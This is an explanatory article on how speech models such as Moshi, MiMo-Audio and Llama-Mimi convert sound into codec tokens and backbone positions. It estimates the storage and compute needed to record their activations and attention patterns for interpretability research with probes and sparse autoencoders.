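# The storage and compute cost of interpreting audio tokens in speech models

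## How a speech model turns sound into activations

A speech-to-speech model is a neural network that takes in speech as sound and answers in sound, without separate programs to transcribe the question and read out the reply. Interpretability research studies what happens inside such networks between input and output. Its basic data are activation vectors. Each is a list of numbers, often thousands long, that a model computes in one layer at one step of its input. Researchers run a model on text or recordings and save these vectors, a process they call harvesting. They then look for patterns in the saved vectors, often by training a second network on them, called a sparse autoencoder.

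Interpreting a speech model takes more storage and compute than interpreting a text model because speech produces more vectors for the same sentence. Saying "please turn off the kitchen lights" takes about two seconds. The written sentence is roughly seven tokens, the word-sized pieces that a language model processes, so a text model computes seven vectors for it in each layer. A speech model instead cuts the sound into short slices of fixed length. Moshi, the open model that Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues presented in *Moshi* (2024), cuts those two seconds into 25 slices and computes 25 vectors in each layer of its main network. Some other designs compute more. Each vector takes up disk space if a researcher keeps it, and computing time if an autoencoder has to learn from it.

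### From sound wave to codes

Moshi's design is public, and several later models copy it, so this section follows the kitchen sentence through it stage by stage. The sentence arrives as a waveform of 48,000 air pressure measurements, taken at 24,000 a second. That sequence is far too long for a large language model, so it is first shortened by a codec, a network that turns sound into discrete codes and back again. Moshi's codec is called Mimi.

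Mimi's encoder is a stack of convolutions, which are layers that merge neighbouring values. Five of them shorten the sequence by factors of 4, 5, 6, 8 and 2, for a total factor of 1,920. Each run of 1,920 measurements, an 80-millisecond slice of sound called a frame, therefore becomes a single vector of 512 numbers. Frame boundaries fall every 80 milliseconds regardless of where words begin, and a word like "kitchen" usually spans several frames.

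A language model predicts by choosing from a finite list, so the codec must convert each frame's 512 continuous numbers into an entry from such a list. It does this with a codebook, a numbered list of reference vectors. The codec finds the entry nearest to the frame and passes on only that entry's number, called the code. However, *SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a codec that uses 80 bits for each frame, for which a single codebook would need 2^80 entries, more than any computer could store.

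The codec uses residual vector quantisation, which applies several short codebooks in sequence, each to the error left by the one before. In a made-up example, a frame has only two numbers, (7.3, 2.6), and the nearest entry in the first codebook is (8, 2). The codec records that entry's code and subtracts the entry from the frame, leaving an error of (−0.7, 0.6). The second codebook holds small corrections, and the one nearest to this error is (−0.5, 0.5). Subtracting it leaves (−0.2, 0.1), which goes to the third codebook, and so on. To decode, the codec looks up the chosen entries and adds them. After two codebooks the sum is (7.5, 2.5), already close to the original, and each further codebook brings it closer. Eight codebooks of 1,024 entries allow 2^80 combinations, as many as a single codebook too large to store, but the codec has to store only 8,192 vectors.

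The early codes thus hold the rough shape of the sound, and the later ones add finer detail. Zeghidour and colleagues made use of this by training their codec with a randomly chosen number of codebooks active, so that a single model can work with few or many codes per frame.

Mimi has eight codebooks of 2,048 entries each, so it produces eight codes per frame. Each code is an audio token, and the kitchen sentence has 200 of them. Défossez and colleagues wanted the first code to carry linguistic content, so they trained it to match the output of WavLM, an existing speech model. In an ordinary residual chain this harmed the sound, probably because the first codebook had to serve two purposes at once. So, unlike in the scheme just described, Mimi's first codebook encodes the frame on its own, the other seven form a residual chain in parallel, and the decoder adds everything up. The first code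 is usually called "semantic" and the other seven "acoustic".

### Through the backbone and back to sound

The codes go to the backbone, the large language-model transformer at the centre of a speech model. Moshi's backbone started as Helium, a text model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and its activation vectors are 4,096 numbers long. A transformer processes a sequence of positions, and each layer computes one vector at each position. If each audio token had its own position, a single voice would take up 100 positions a second. Défossez and colleagues estimated that five minutes would then take up 30,000 positions, which they considered too many for a model that has to answer live.

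Moshi lets all the tokens of one moment share a position. Each token has a learned vector, its embedding, and Moshi adds these embeddings together. The sum has 17 terms: eight codes for the user's voice, eight for Moshi's own voice, and one text token for the words Moshi is saying. The first layer receives only this summed vector, so the backbone never processes the 17 tokens separately. This is why Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, count timesteps rather than tokens when they analyse models of this kind.

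*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) studies models that arrange speech units and text tokens in a single sequence, where each speech unit has its own position. In these models, unlike in Moshi, the number of tokens equals the number of positions.

Moshi's acoustic codes run one step behind the semantic code, because Défossez and colleagues found that a short delay made the generated speech more stable. Each position therefore combines the semantic code of one frame with the acoustic codes of the frame before it, which matters to anyone matching a saved vector to a moment in the recording.

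The last layer of the backbone outputs one vector per position. A simple output layer uses this vector to pick the next text token, and the depth transformer, a network much smaller than the backbone, uses it to pick the audio codes. *Depth* refers to the stack of codebooks within a frame. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), which reuses the design at reduced scale, describes the large transformer as advancing once per frame while the depth transformer resolves "one codebook after another" within it. Each code depends on those already chosen. Moshi's depth transformer has 6 layers with vectors of 1,024 numbers, and it produces its own activations over several steps per frame.

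Papers differ on how many codes Moshi predicts per frame. *DiffuPlex* (2026) gives eight for Moshi and 16 for PersonaPlex, a later model that also predicts the user's side of the conversation. *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (Ohashi, Iizuka and colleagues, 2025) and *Human-1* (Singh, Dhir and colleagues, 2026), which adapt Moshi to Japanese and Hindi respectively, both describe 16. The difference arises partly because Défossez and colleagues, in the original Moshi paper, also modelled the user's codes, which let them simulate whole dialogues. In a live conversation, the real user's codes replace the predicted ones. The backbone has one position per frame in either case.

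Finally Mimi's decoder turns the eight codes for Moshi's own voice into 80 milliseconds of sound, and the cycle starts again.

This process repeats even when Moshi is silent. Moshi is a full-duplex model, which means it can listen and speak at the same time, whereas a half-duplex model waits for the user to finish before it replies. During the two seconds of the kitchen sentence, Moshi also generates 25 frames of its own, which decode to near silence, and fills its text stream with padding. Padding makes up about 65% of the text tokens in English conversation. A full-duplex model therefore produces as many activation vectors during a pause as during speech of the same length. Such models are no longer confined to research. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* announced in September 2026 that outside developers could build on the full-duplex voice model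 from ChatGPT.

### What researchers record, and how they read it

Each position has a running vector that starts as the summed embedding. Every layer takes this vector as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector equals the starting embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers communicate only through it. Each layer's attention mechanism also copies information from earlier positions, so the vector at "lights" can hold traces of "kitchen".

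When researchers say they recorded a model's activations at layer 20, they usually mean they saved the residual stream vector at that layer for every position. These vectors are useful because they can contain information that never reaches the output.

Researchers can read these activations with little compute. The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to an activation vector from the middle of the network and shows which tokens that vector already makes likely. Its inventor, nostalgebraist, warned in *interpreting GPT* (2020) that it reveals only some of the information in the activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property, such as the current word, from the vectors. Unlike the logit lens, it needs labelled examples, but it can detect properties that have no token. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) used simple trained predictors of this kind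 to recover loudness and pitch from the layers of speech models.

Sternberg and colleagues applied the logit lens and probes to models trained only to predict the next token, not to transcribe speech. The written form of the spoken word still appeared in the middle layers. In one model with 3 billion parameters, the correct word was among the top ten candidates at some layer for 62% of words with the logit lens and 88% with a probe. To get the higher figure, they trained each probe on 5 million positions.

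Chang and colleagues tracked PersonaPlex's activations timestep by timestep during interruptions. When a user cut in while the model was talking, the activations stayed weighted toward the model's own speech for seven or eight timesteps, about 0.6 seconds, before shifting to the incoming words, and the model tended to miss the start of what the user said. The researchers then built a correction from the difference between recorded activations in the two states and added it at the moment of interruption, which raised correct answers from 28% to 45%. A recording that kept, say, one vector per second would have been too coarse to locate the delay.

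A probe finds only what a researcher thought to look for, and the logit lens finds only what lines up with the model's vocabulary. Researchers also can't simply interpret the 4,096 numbers one at a time. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so a single coordinate need not mean anything. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model also represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property a direction and letting the directions overlap.

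A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to recover those directions without a list of properties to start from. It consists of two equations:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is an activation vector of n numbers. The SAE's encoder multiplies x by a matrix W_enc, adds an offset b_enc, and applies a function σ that sets most entries to zero. The output f(x) has m entries, where m is much larger than n, and each entry measures how strongly one feature is present. Each feature also has a column in the decoder matrix W_dec, which is a direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each active feature's column by the feature's strength, then adds up the results and the offset b_dec to get the reconstruction x̂. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same equations for text models, and Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues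 (2026) use them for audio in *AudioSAE*.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce the reconstruction loss, which is the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² between the original vector and the rebuilt one. With thousands of features available, an SAE could rebuild x from a meaningless mixture of all of them, so training also needs the sparsity rule. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep the k largest entries of f(x) and set the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active features directly. An older method penalizes the total strength of all features, but the penalty needs tuning and shrinks every active feature towards zero.

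*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses vectors of 896 numbers, a dictionary of 16,384 features, and a k of 50, so each vector uses about 0.3% of the dictionary on average. The number of features varies between vectors because this SAE variant applies the limit across a batch. The features are unlabeled, so to find out what one represents, the researchers collect the positions where it is most active and cut a short audio clip around each. This requires the recordings and the exact timing as well as the vectors.

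Aparin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features for laughter and whispering in speech models. By adjusting features, they also cut by 70% the rate at which Whisper, a speech recogniser, detected speech where there was none. SAEs lose information, though. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest SAE, the model's predictions worsened to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Aparin and colleagues also cite work on text in which SAE features classified no better than plain probes, which take far less compute to train.

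This kind of SAE processes each vector separately and has no information about which vectors were adjacent in time. The kitchen sentence gives it 25 training examples per layer, even if several come from the same drawn-out vowel.

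## How many activation vectors one second of speech produces

Each layer of the backbone computes one activation vector per position, so the number of vectors depends on the position rate, which is the number of positions a second of sound takes up. The position rate is easy to confuse with the frame rate and the token rate. The frame rate is the number of slices the codec cuts each second of sound into. The token rate is the number of codes the codec produces per second, which equals the frame rate times the number of codebooks. One voice in Moshi has 12.5 frames, 100 audio tokens and 12.5 positions a second.

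The number of backbone vectors a researcher collects depends only on the position rate, which can't be predicted from the frame rate or the audio token rate. *MiMo-Audio* (2025), the report on an open speech model from Xiaomi, gives 25 frames and 200 audio tokens a second, twice Moshi's figures for one voice, but the model's backbone runs at 6.25 positions a second, half of Moshi's rate. *Llama-Mimi* (Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues, 2025) uses Moshi's codec with only four codebooks, which halves the token rate to 50 a second, but its backbone runs at 50 positions a second. From most to fewest audio tokens per second, the order is MiMo-Audio, Moshi, Llama-Mimi, and the order by activation vectors is the reverse.

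Papers use "frame rate" for both the codec and the backbone. *FlexiSLM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the frame rate of Alibaba's Fun-Audio-Chat as 25 Hz in one table, with 5 in brackets, and as 5 Hz in another. Both figures are correct, because the model produces 25 speech tokens per second of speech while its backbone runs five times. The 5 Hz figure is the right one for counting backbone vectors.

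Recording several layers multiplies the number of vectors by the number of layers recorded. Moshi's backbone has 32 layers and produces 12.5 vectors per second at each one, so recording all of them yields 12.5 × 32 = 400 vectors per second of conversation. The depth transformer's activations would add to this total.

### Fitting several codebooks into one sequence

A codec with eight codebooks produces eight codes per frame, but a transformer processes a single sequence of positions. The simplest way to turn the codes into a sequence is to flatten them, placing all eight codes of the first frame before all eight of the second, and so on. *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023) gives the length of the flattened sequence as duration times frame rate times number of codebooks. Mimi has eight codebooks and produces 12.5 frames a second, so one second of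 speech takes up 100 positions.

Flattening lets a model choose each code based on every earlier one. This helps because the codes within a frame depend on one another, since most codebooks encode the error left by the one before. A model that picks all of a frame's codes at once can't account for those dependencies. Copet and colleagues point out that only flattening can in theory reproduce the distribution of the codes exactly.

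Sugiura and colleagues tested whether the advantage justifies the longer sequences. They trained Llama-Mimi alongside CSM, a model of similar size that uses the same four codebooks but, like Moshi, has one position per frame and a small depth transformer. Llama-Mimi, the flattened model, did better on most tests. It scored 85% against CSM's 77.5% on a test of whether a model prefers recordings with a consistent speaker. The researchers attribute its better results to all its tokens being able to attend to one another directly. However, the longer sequences forced them to cut their training clips to 20 seconds, which at 50 positions a second takes up 1,000 of the 1,024 positions they allowed.

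Sugiura and colleagues also varied the number of codebooks from two to four to eight, which in a flattened model means 25, 50 and 100 positions a second. As the number rose, the generated voice's similarity to the original speaker increased from 0.20 to 0.47, but the score for what it said fell from 3.53 to 2.54 on a ten-point scale. They suspect that the longer sequence partly caused the decline. Developers therefore have reasons to keep the position rate low even if nobody plans to store the activations.

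Moshi avoids the extra length by adding the 17 embeddings for each timestep into one vector. Singh and colleagues count 17 parallel streams, while Shih, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *RetroThinker*, count three because they treat all the codes for one voice as a single stream. The number of vectors is 12.5 a second under either count, because Défossez and colleagues state that the large transformer takes one step per timestep, however many streams run in parallel.

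MusicGen, the music generator that Copet and colleagues built, uses a compromise called the delay pattern, in which each codebook runs one step behind the one before it. At step three, for example, the model handles the third code of frame one, the second of frame two and the first of frame three. Later codes can thus depend on earlier ones from the same frame, as in a flattened model, but the codes at each step still share a position.

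The delay pattern adds only a few steps at the end, one fewer than the number of codebooks, so for practical purposes a delayed model's position rate equals its frame rate. *UALM* (2025), which describes an audio model with the same arrangement, gives the example of a ten-second clip with 4,000 tokens. With eight codebooks, that is 500 frames, and the delay pattern needs 500 + 8 − 1 = 507 steps. MusicGen has four codebooks at 50 Hz, so 30 seconds of music take about 1,500 steps, while flattening would need 6,000.

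The delay complicates the timing because MusicGen spreads each frame's codes over four consecutive positions, so each position mixes codes from four frames. In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on MusicGen's activations and found that a single step, about 20 milliseconds of music, was too short for a listener to interpret. They averaged each feature's activity over whole clips, most about ten seconds long, before trying to name the feature.

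### Single codebooks, grouped frames and continuous input

Some developers use a codec with only one codebook, which makes the frame rate, token rate and position rate equal, at least while the sequence contains only sound. Zeng, Du and colleagues (2024) used 12.5 codes a second in *GLM-4-Voice*, and *MOSS-Speech* (2025) describes a model that adopts the same rate. CosyVoice3, the text-to-speech model studied in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, uses 25 codes a second.

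Text can break that equality. When GLM-4-Voice replies, it writes text and speech into one sequence, alternating 13 text tokens with 26 speech tokens. Those 39 positions cover 2.08 seconds of speech, or 18.75 positions a second. Zeng and colleagues chose the proportion so that the text would always stay ahead of the speech, so the text of a reply runs out well before the sound does. Averaged over a whole reply, the rate should be closer to 16 positions a second, with 12.5 for the speech and about three for the text spoken in that second. Moshi also writes text as it speaks, but it adds the text into existing positions, so the position rate doesn't rise.

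A position can also hold several frames. MiMo-Audio groups four consecutive frames of eight codes each, and a small network called a patch encoder turns these 32 codes into a single input for the backbone. Each position therefore covers 160 milliseconds. Another small network then generates codes from the backbone's output at the full 25 frames a second. *Fun-Audio-Chat Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar scheme with groups of five. This reduces 25 tokens a second to five positions, and it cut the GPU time for training by nearly half. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) applies grouping to the model's own speech. The backbone produces one vector, a small decoder generates several audio tokens from it, and the whole group goes back into the backbone as one input.

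Grouping lets a model use more audio tokens without adding positions in the backbone. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the audio tokenizer in Xiaomi's later model uses 20 codebooks at 25 Hz, which makes 500 audio tokens a second, two and a half times as many as in MiMo-Audio. The backbone still receives 6.25 positions a second, each now representing 80 tokens.

In many models, an encoder turns incoming speech into continuous vectors rather than codes, and a small adapter passes them to the backbone. Whisper's encoder, WavLM and HuBERT each produce 50 vectors per second of speech. Studying such an encoder directly, as Aparin and colleagues did with Whisper, therefore yields 50 vectors per second from each layer. A backbone that receives the encoder's output would also have 50 positions per second, unless something shortened the sequence first.

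Most designs shorten the audio sequence before it reaches the backbone. *D2* (2026), which converts two turn-based models to full duplex, describes how both do this. LLaMA-Omni 2 joins every five Whisper vectors into one, which leaves ten positions a second. Qwen3-Omni's own encoder reduces the sound to 12.5 vectors a second. In both models the backbone answers in text and a separate network turns the text into speech, so while the model is talking, its backbone produces activations at roughly the rate of a text model.

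NVIDIA's full-duplex model divides the work the same way, but its backbone runs at a fixed rate. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) explains that the encoder delivers one vector every 80 milliseconds, and the model adds to it the embeddings of its latest text token and of its latest token on a channel for calling software tools, so that all three take up one position. The codec for the outgoing voice has 31 codebooks, or 387.5 codes a second, but a separate speech decoder handles these codes and the backbone never receives them, so an estimate of backbone positions based on codebooks would be too high by a factor of 31.

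### How low the rate can go

Lower position rates reduce the compute needed to run a model, but one limit on how far they can fall is the codec. *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026) reports that a speech recogniser made more errors on speech passed through codecs with longer frames, getting 7% of words wrong at 12.5 Hz, 15% at 6.25 Hz and 29% at 3.125 Hz. Zeng and colleagues saw a similar increase with their own codec, from 8% at 12.5 Hz to 14% at 6.25 Hz, and chose 12.5 Hz.

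Grouping avoids this limit because the codec keeps its short frames and only the backbone processes fewer positions per second. Grouping also works with continuous vectors instead of codes. The speech generator in *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) compresses 25 continuous vectors per second into 6.25 positions.

Li and colleagues instead made the rate depend on the sound. Their model, FlexiSLM, compares each frame with the next and merges the two if they are similar enough, so a drawn-out vowel or a silence takes up fewer positions than a burst of consonants. Users can set the average rate anywhere up to 12.5 Hz. At 6.25 Hz the model took about half as long to answer as at 12.5 Hz, but its error rate in transcribing clear recordings rose from 2.0% to 2.6%. At 4 Hz, the lowest setting tested, the error rate reached 4.5%. Because a position no longer corresponds to a fixed length of time,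 interpretability researchers have to save each position's duration along with its vector.

The table below lists recent speech models, most with open weights, by position rate. If a speech model is built on a published text model, the table also names the text model, because its vector length carries over to the speech model.

| Model | Frames per second | Codes per frame | Audio tokens per second | Backbone positions per second | Backbone | Source |
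|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Mimi | 12.5 | 4 | 50 | 50 | Llama-3.2-1B or Llama-3.1-8B | Sugiura and colleagues |
| GLM-4-Voice | 12.5 | 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 listening, up to 18.75 replying | GLM-4-9B | Zeng and colleagues |
| Moshi | 12.5 | 8 per voice | 200 for two voices | 12.5 | Helium 7B, vectors of 4,096 | Défossez and colleagues |
| MOSS-Speech | 12.5 | 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 | Qwen3-8B | *MOSS-Speech* |
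| NemotronLabs VoiceChat | 12.5 | none in, 31 out | 387.5 out | 12.5 | Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* |
| Qwen3-Omni | 12.5 | none in, 16 out | 200 out | 12.5 listening, text rate replying | Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B "Thinker" | *D2* |
| FlexiSLM | variable, up to 12.5 | 1 | up to 12.5 | 4 to 12.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Li and colleagues |
| LLaMA-Omni 2 | 50 in | none in | none in | 10 listening, text rate replying | Qwen2.5, 7B version | *D2* |
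| MiMo-Audio | 25 | 8 | 200 | 6.25 | MiMo-7B | *MiMo-Audio* |
| MiMo-V2.6 | 25 | 20 | 500 | 6.25 | Flash: vectors of 4,096; Pro: 6,144 | *MiMo-V2.6* |
| Fun-Audio-Chat 8B | 25 | 1 | 25 | 5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | *Fun-Audio-Chat Technical Report* |

A large model can produce a large recording even at a low position rate, because it has more layers. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 70 layers, so recording all of them gives about 438 vectors a second, slightly more than Moshi's 400. Each vector is also 50% longer than Moshi's.

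### How many positions per text token

Comparing speech with text requires the ratio of positions to text tokens. No published study seems to measure this ratio directly, so it has to be calculated from the number of text tokens in a second of speech. If someone speaks 150 words a minute and a tokenizer uses 1.3 tokens per English word, that makes 195 tokens a minute, or 3.25 a second. Speech researchers use similar figures. Défossez and colleagues put English at around three to four text tokens a second, and *Fun-Audio-Chat Technical Report* gives about three.

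Dividing the position rate by the text rate gives the number of backbone positions for each text token:

| Positions per second | At 3 text tokens a second | At 3.25 | At 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 6.25 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 12.5 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 25 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 16.7 | 15.4 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 33.3 | 30.8 | 25.0 |

For the same words, Moshi produces about four times as many vectors per layer as a text model, CosyVoice3 about eight times and Llama-Mimi about 15 times. Flattening Moshi's eight codebooks would raise its ratio to about 31. Fun-Audio-Chat is within a factor of two of text. The layout of the codes affects these ratios far more than the uncertainty about the text rate, which shifts each one by no more than about a quarter.

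Speaking speed can further change the ratio of audio positions to text tokens. The number of positions depends on how long the audio lasts, so slower speech produces more positions for the same words. Moshi's ratio is 5.8 at 100 words a minute and 2.9 at 200. In an experiment with CosyVoice3, adjusting an SAE feature for speech rate changed how long the model took to read the same sentences aloud. The average duration was 3.96 seconds without adjustment, 2.75 seconds at one extreme and 10.57 at the other. At 25 positions a second, those averages correspond to 99, 69 and 264 positions.

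The number of positions per text token also depends on the language, partly because of the tokenizer. Padding makes up about 65% of Moshi's text stream in English, which leaves some 4.4 of the 12.5 slots per second for other tokens. In the Hindi version, padding makes up about 75%, which leaves 3.1. Moshi therefore has about 2.9 positions per occupied text slot in English and 4 in Hindi, although its position rate is the same in both. Singh and colleagues suggest that their tokenizer, trained specifically on Hindi, needs fewer tokens per second of speech. A tokenizer poorly suited to a language would break words into more pieces, so speech would seem to need fewer positions relative to text.

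Pauses raise the ratio of audio positions to text tokens if the model keeps processing audio during them. In the Hindi conversations that Singh and colleagues recorded, each minute contained about 10.5 seconds of pauses within one person's speech and 8.5 seconds of gaps between speakers. If people speak at 150 words a minute only during the remaining 41 seconds, the text rate over the whole minute falls to 2.2 tokens a second, and Moshi's ratio rises from 3.8 to 5.6. Moshi produces nearly 240 positions during the 19 silent seconds. "About four times" is therefore right for continuous English speech but too low for an ordinary conversation.

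### When two people talk at once

Défossez and colleagues cite an estimate that overlapping speech makes up 10 to 20% of spoken time. In Moshi, overlap adds no activation vectors, because every position already includes eight codes for each voice, whether or not that voice is speaking. The rates stay at 200 audio tokens and 12.5 positions a second.

A flattened model that kept the two voices apart would need a position for every one of those tokens, or 200 positions a second. It would need that many throughout the conversation, since it has to encode the silent channel too. The rate doubles because each voice has its own channel. If a single microphone picks up both voices, the codec encodes the mixture as one sound, and even a flattened model needs only 100 positions a second. Copet and colleagues found that their music model could generate stereo sound without extra computation because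 it handles codebooks in parallel.

When two people talk at once, there are two transcripts to compare the audio with. If each person speaks at 150 words a minute, together they produce 6.5 text tokens a second. Moshi's ratio of positions to text tokens drops from 3.8 to 1.9. The ratio for a flattened two-channel model, with 200 positions a second, also halves, from about 62 to about 31, because the positions that had encoded silence now encode speech. Moshi's apparent saving arises because each vector encodes twice as many words, and an autoencoder trained on those vectors has to separate the two speakers again.

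## How much storage the activations take, from one clip to a long conversation

Recording every layer of Moshi's backbone during the two-second kitchen sentence yields 25 × 32 = 800 vectors, which take up 6.6 megabytes. One formula gives the figure for any recording and any model:

bytes = position rate × seconds × layers × recording sites per layer × vector width × bytes per number

The model's developers set the position rate and the vector width, the number of values in each vector. To change either one, a researcher has to pick a different model.

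The researcher chooses everything else. The number of seconds is how long the model runs, including pauses. The number of layers can range from one to all the layers in the backbone. A recording site is a point within a layer where the researcher copies out a vector. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used three sites in each layer of a family of text models: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP (the part of a layer that processes each position separately) and the residual stream after both. Recording at three sites of equal width triples the total. If the widths differ, the researcher has to calculate the storage for each site separately. Moshi's MLP, for example, expands each vector to 11,264 numbers before shrinking it again, and the expanded vector takes 2.75 times as much space as a residual stream vector.

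The last factor is numerical precision. A 16-bit number takes two bytes and a 32-bit number takes four, so *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) doubled its storage by saving everything in 32 bits.

The formula gives results close to the totals that Lieberum and colleagues published. They saved vectors from Google's Gemma 2 9B, each 3,584 numbers long, for 8 billion text tokens. For one site in one layer, the formula gives 115 terabytes, and they report about 110. For three sites in every layer of that model and a smaller Gemma 2 model together, the formula gives about 20,000 terabytes, and they report about 19,000.

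Compression can reduce the total somewhat. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes saving activations from one layer of the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking over 3 billion tokens. Each vector has 7,168 numbers, so at 16 bits per number the formula gives 43 terabytes. The compressed files took about 33 terabytes, roughly a quarter less.

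### One hour of conversation

Moshi uses 12.5 positions a second, so an hour of conversation has 45,000 positions. Each residual stream vector holds 4,096 numbers and takes 8,192 bytes at 16 bits per number. Storing the vectors for the full hour takes 0.37 gigabytes for one layer and 11.8 gigabytes for all 32.

The table repeats the calculation for other position rates, with one site per layer and a backbone of Moshi's size. The transcript row assumes continuous speech at 3.25 text tokens a second and a text model with the same dimensions, such as Helium. All the totals are calculated from the formula, not measured.

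| Input | Positions per second | Positions in an hour | One layer | All 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text transcript | 3.25 | 11,700 | 0.10 GB | 3.1 GB |
| Speech, four 25 Hz frames per position | 6.25 | 22,500 | 0.18 GB | 5.9 GB |
| Speech, as in Moshi | 12.5 | 45,000 | 0.37 GB | 11.8 GB |
| Speech, four codebooks flattened | 50 | 180,000 | 1.5 GB | 47 GB |
| Speech, eight codebooks flattened | 100 | 360,000 | 2.9 GB | 94 GB |

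The 50 Hz row matches the larger version of Llama-Mimi, whose text backbone also has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Because its training clips lasted at most 20 seconds, a researcher would probably have to cut the hour into 180 clips of that length. The 100 Hz row covers a single voice, and flattening both of Moshi's voices would double the storage to 189 GB.

For MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with its 70 layers and longer vectors, an hour comes to 19 GB despite the low position rate.

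None of these totals is large for a modern disk, but activations take far more space than the input that produces them. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes autoencoders for a text model with vectors as long as Moshi's, puts a text token at 2 bytes and its activation vector at about 8,000, or 4,096 times as much for a single layer. Moshi's input takes more space, about 24 bytes per position for 16 audio codes and one text token, so a layer's vector is about 340 times larger. An hour of codes fits in 1.1 megabytes. The uncompressed sound of both voices for that hour would take about 350 megabytes, nearly as much as one layer of activations.

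Storage becomes a serious constraint with collections of recordings. In *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Riera, Brusco and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Moshi talk to each other in 2,880 conversations of 100 seconds, about 80 hours in all. They extracted the final backbone layer's vector at every frame. At 16 bits per value, these vectors would take about 29.5 GB for each copy, or 59 GB for the pair. Storing all 32 layers for both copies would take 1.9 terabytes.

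Training corpora would take even more storage. Moshi's developers used 2,000 hours of telephone calls to teach it to handle two voices, and one layer's vectors for those calls would take 0.74 terabytes. For the 26,000 hours of Hindi conversation that Singh and colleagues collected, one layer's vectors would take 9.6 terabytes, and all 32 layers would take 307 terabytes.

### Attention patterns and long conversations

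The storage for activation vectors grows in proportion to a conversation's length, so two hours take twice the space of one. Some researchers also want to save attention patterns, which grow much faster. Each layer of Moshi's backbone has 32 attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to later ones. For each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, which sets how much it copies from each. The table of these weights is the head's attention pattern. It could show, for instance, which moment of a question a head copied from while Moshi was answering.

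A pattern has an entry for every pair of positions, so doubling the length of a conversation quadruples the number of entries. Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Stream*, calculate that one pattern over 100,000 positions takes 20 GB in 16-bit numbers. Moshi would reach that length after two hours and 13 minutes. By the same calculation, one hour takes 4 GB per head. About half of the entries are always zero because a position can't draw on later ones, and leaving out these zeros reduces the figure to 2 GB. Moshi's backbone has 32 × 32 = 1,024 heads, so the patterns for one hour take about 2 TB, roughly 175 times as much as the vectors.

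The gap between speech and text also widens. The hour of speech has 3.8 times as many positions as its transcript, so its patterns have nearly 15 times as many entries (3.8²). The transcript's patterns take about 0.14 terabytes.

These sums assume that every position can attend to the whole conversation so far, but Moshi's context is limited. Défossez and colleagues give it as 3,000 steps, which is four minutes at 12.5 steps a second, although they mention five minutes in their introduction. If the model runs for longer with a sliding window, each head computes at most 3,000 weights per position. The attention patterns for an hour then take about 0.27 terabytes instead of 2, and each further hour adds about the same amount.

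| Length of conversation | Positions | Vectors, all 32 layers | Attention patterns, no window | Attention patterns, 3,000-step window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 25 | 0.007 GB | 0.0007 GB | 0.0007 GB |
| 100 seconds | 1,250 | 0.33 GB | 1.6 GB | 1.6 GB |
| 4 minutes | 3,000 | 0.79 GB | 9.2 GB | 9.2 GB |
| 1 hour | 45,000 | 11.8 GB | 2,070 GB | 267 GB |
| 8 hours | 360,000 | 94 GB | 133,000 GB | 2,200 GB |

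For clips under about 20 seconds, the patterns take less space than the vectors. Beyond that they take more, with or without the window.

The window reduces the storage needed for attention patterns by removing direct access to the earlier conversation. At minute 50, no head can copy anything directly from minute 10, and information from then can only arrive through positions in between. A speech model that could attend over a full hour would need the larger amount of storage. Helium's own context was 4,096 text tokens, which covers about 21 minutes of talk at normal speaking speed. Moshi's window has nearly three-quarters as many steps but covers only four minutes. With each model limited to its own window, patterns for the hour of speech take about 3.3 times as much space as those for the transcript, down from 15 times without the windows. The vectors take the same space as before because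 the number of positions doesn't change.

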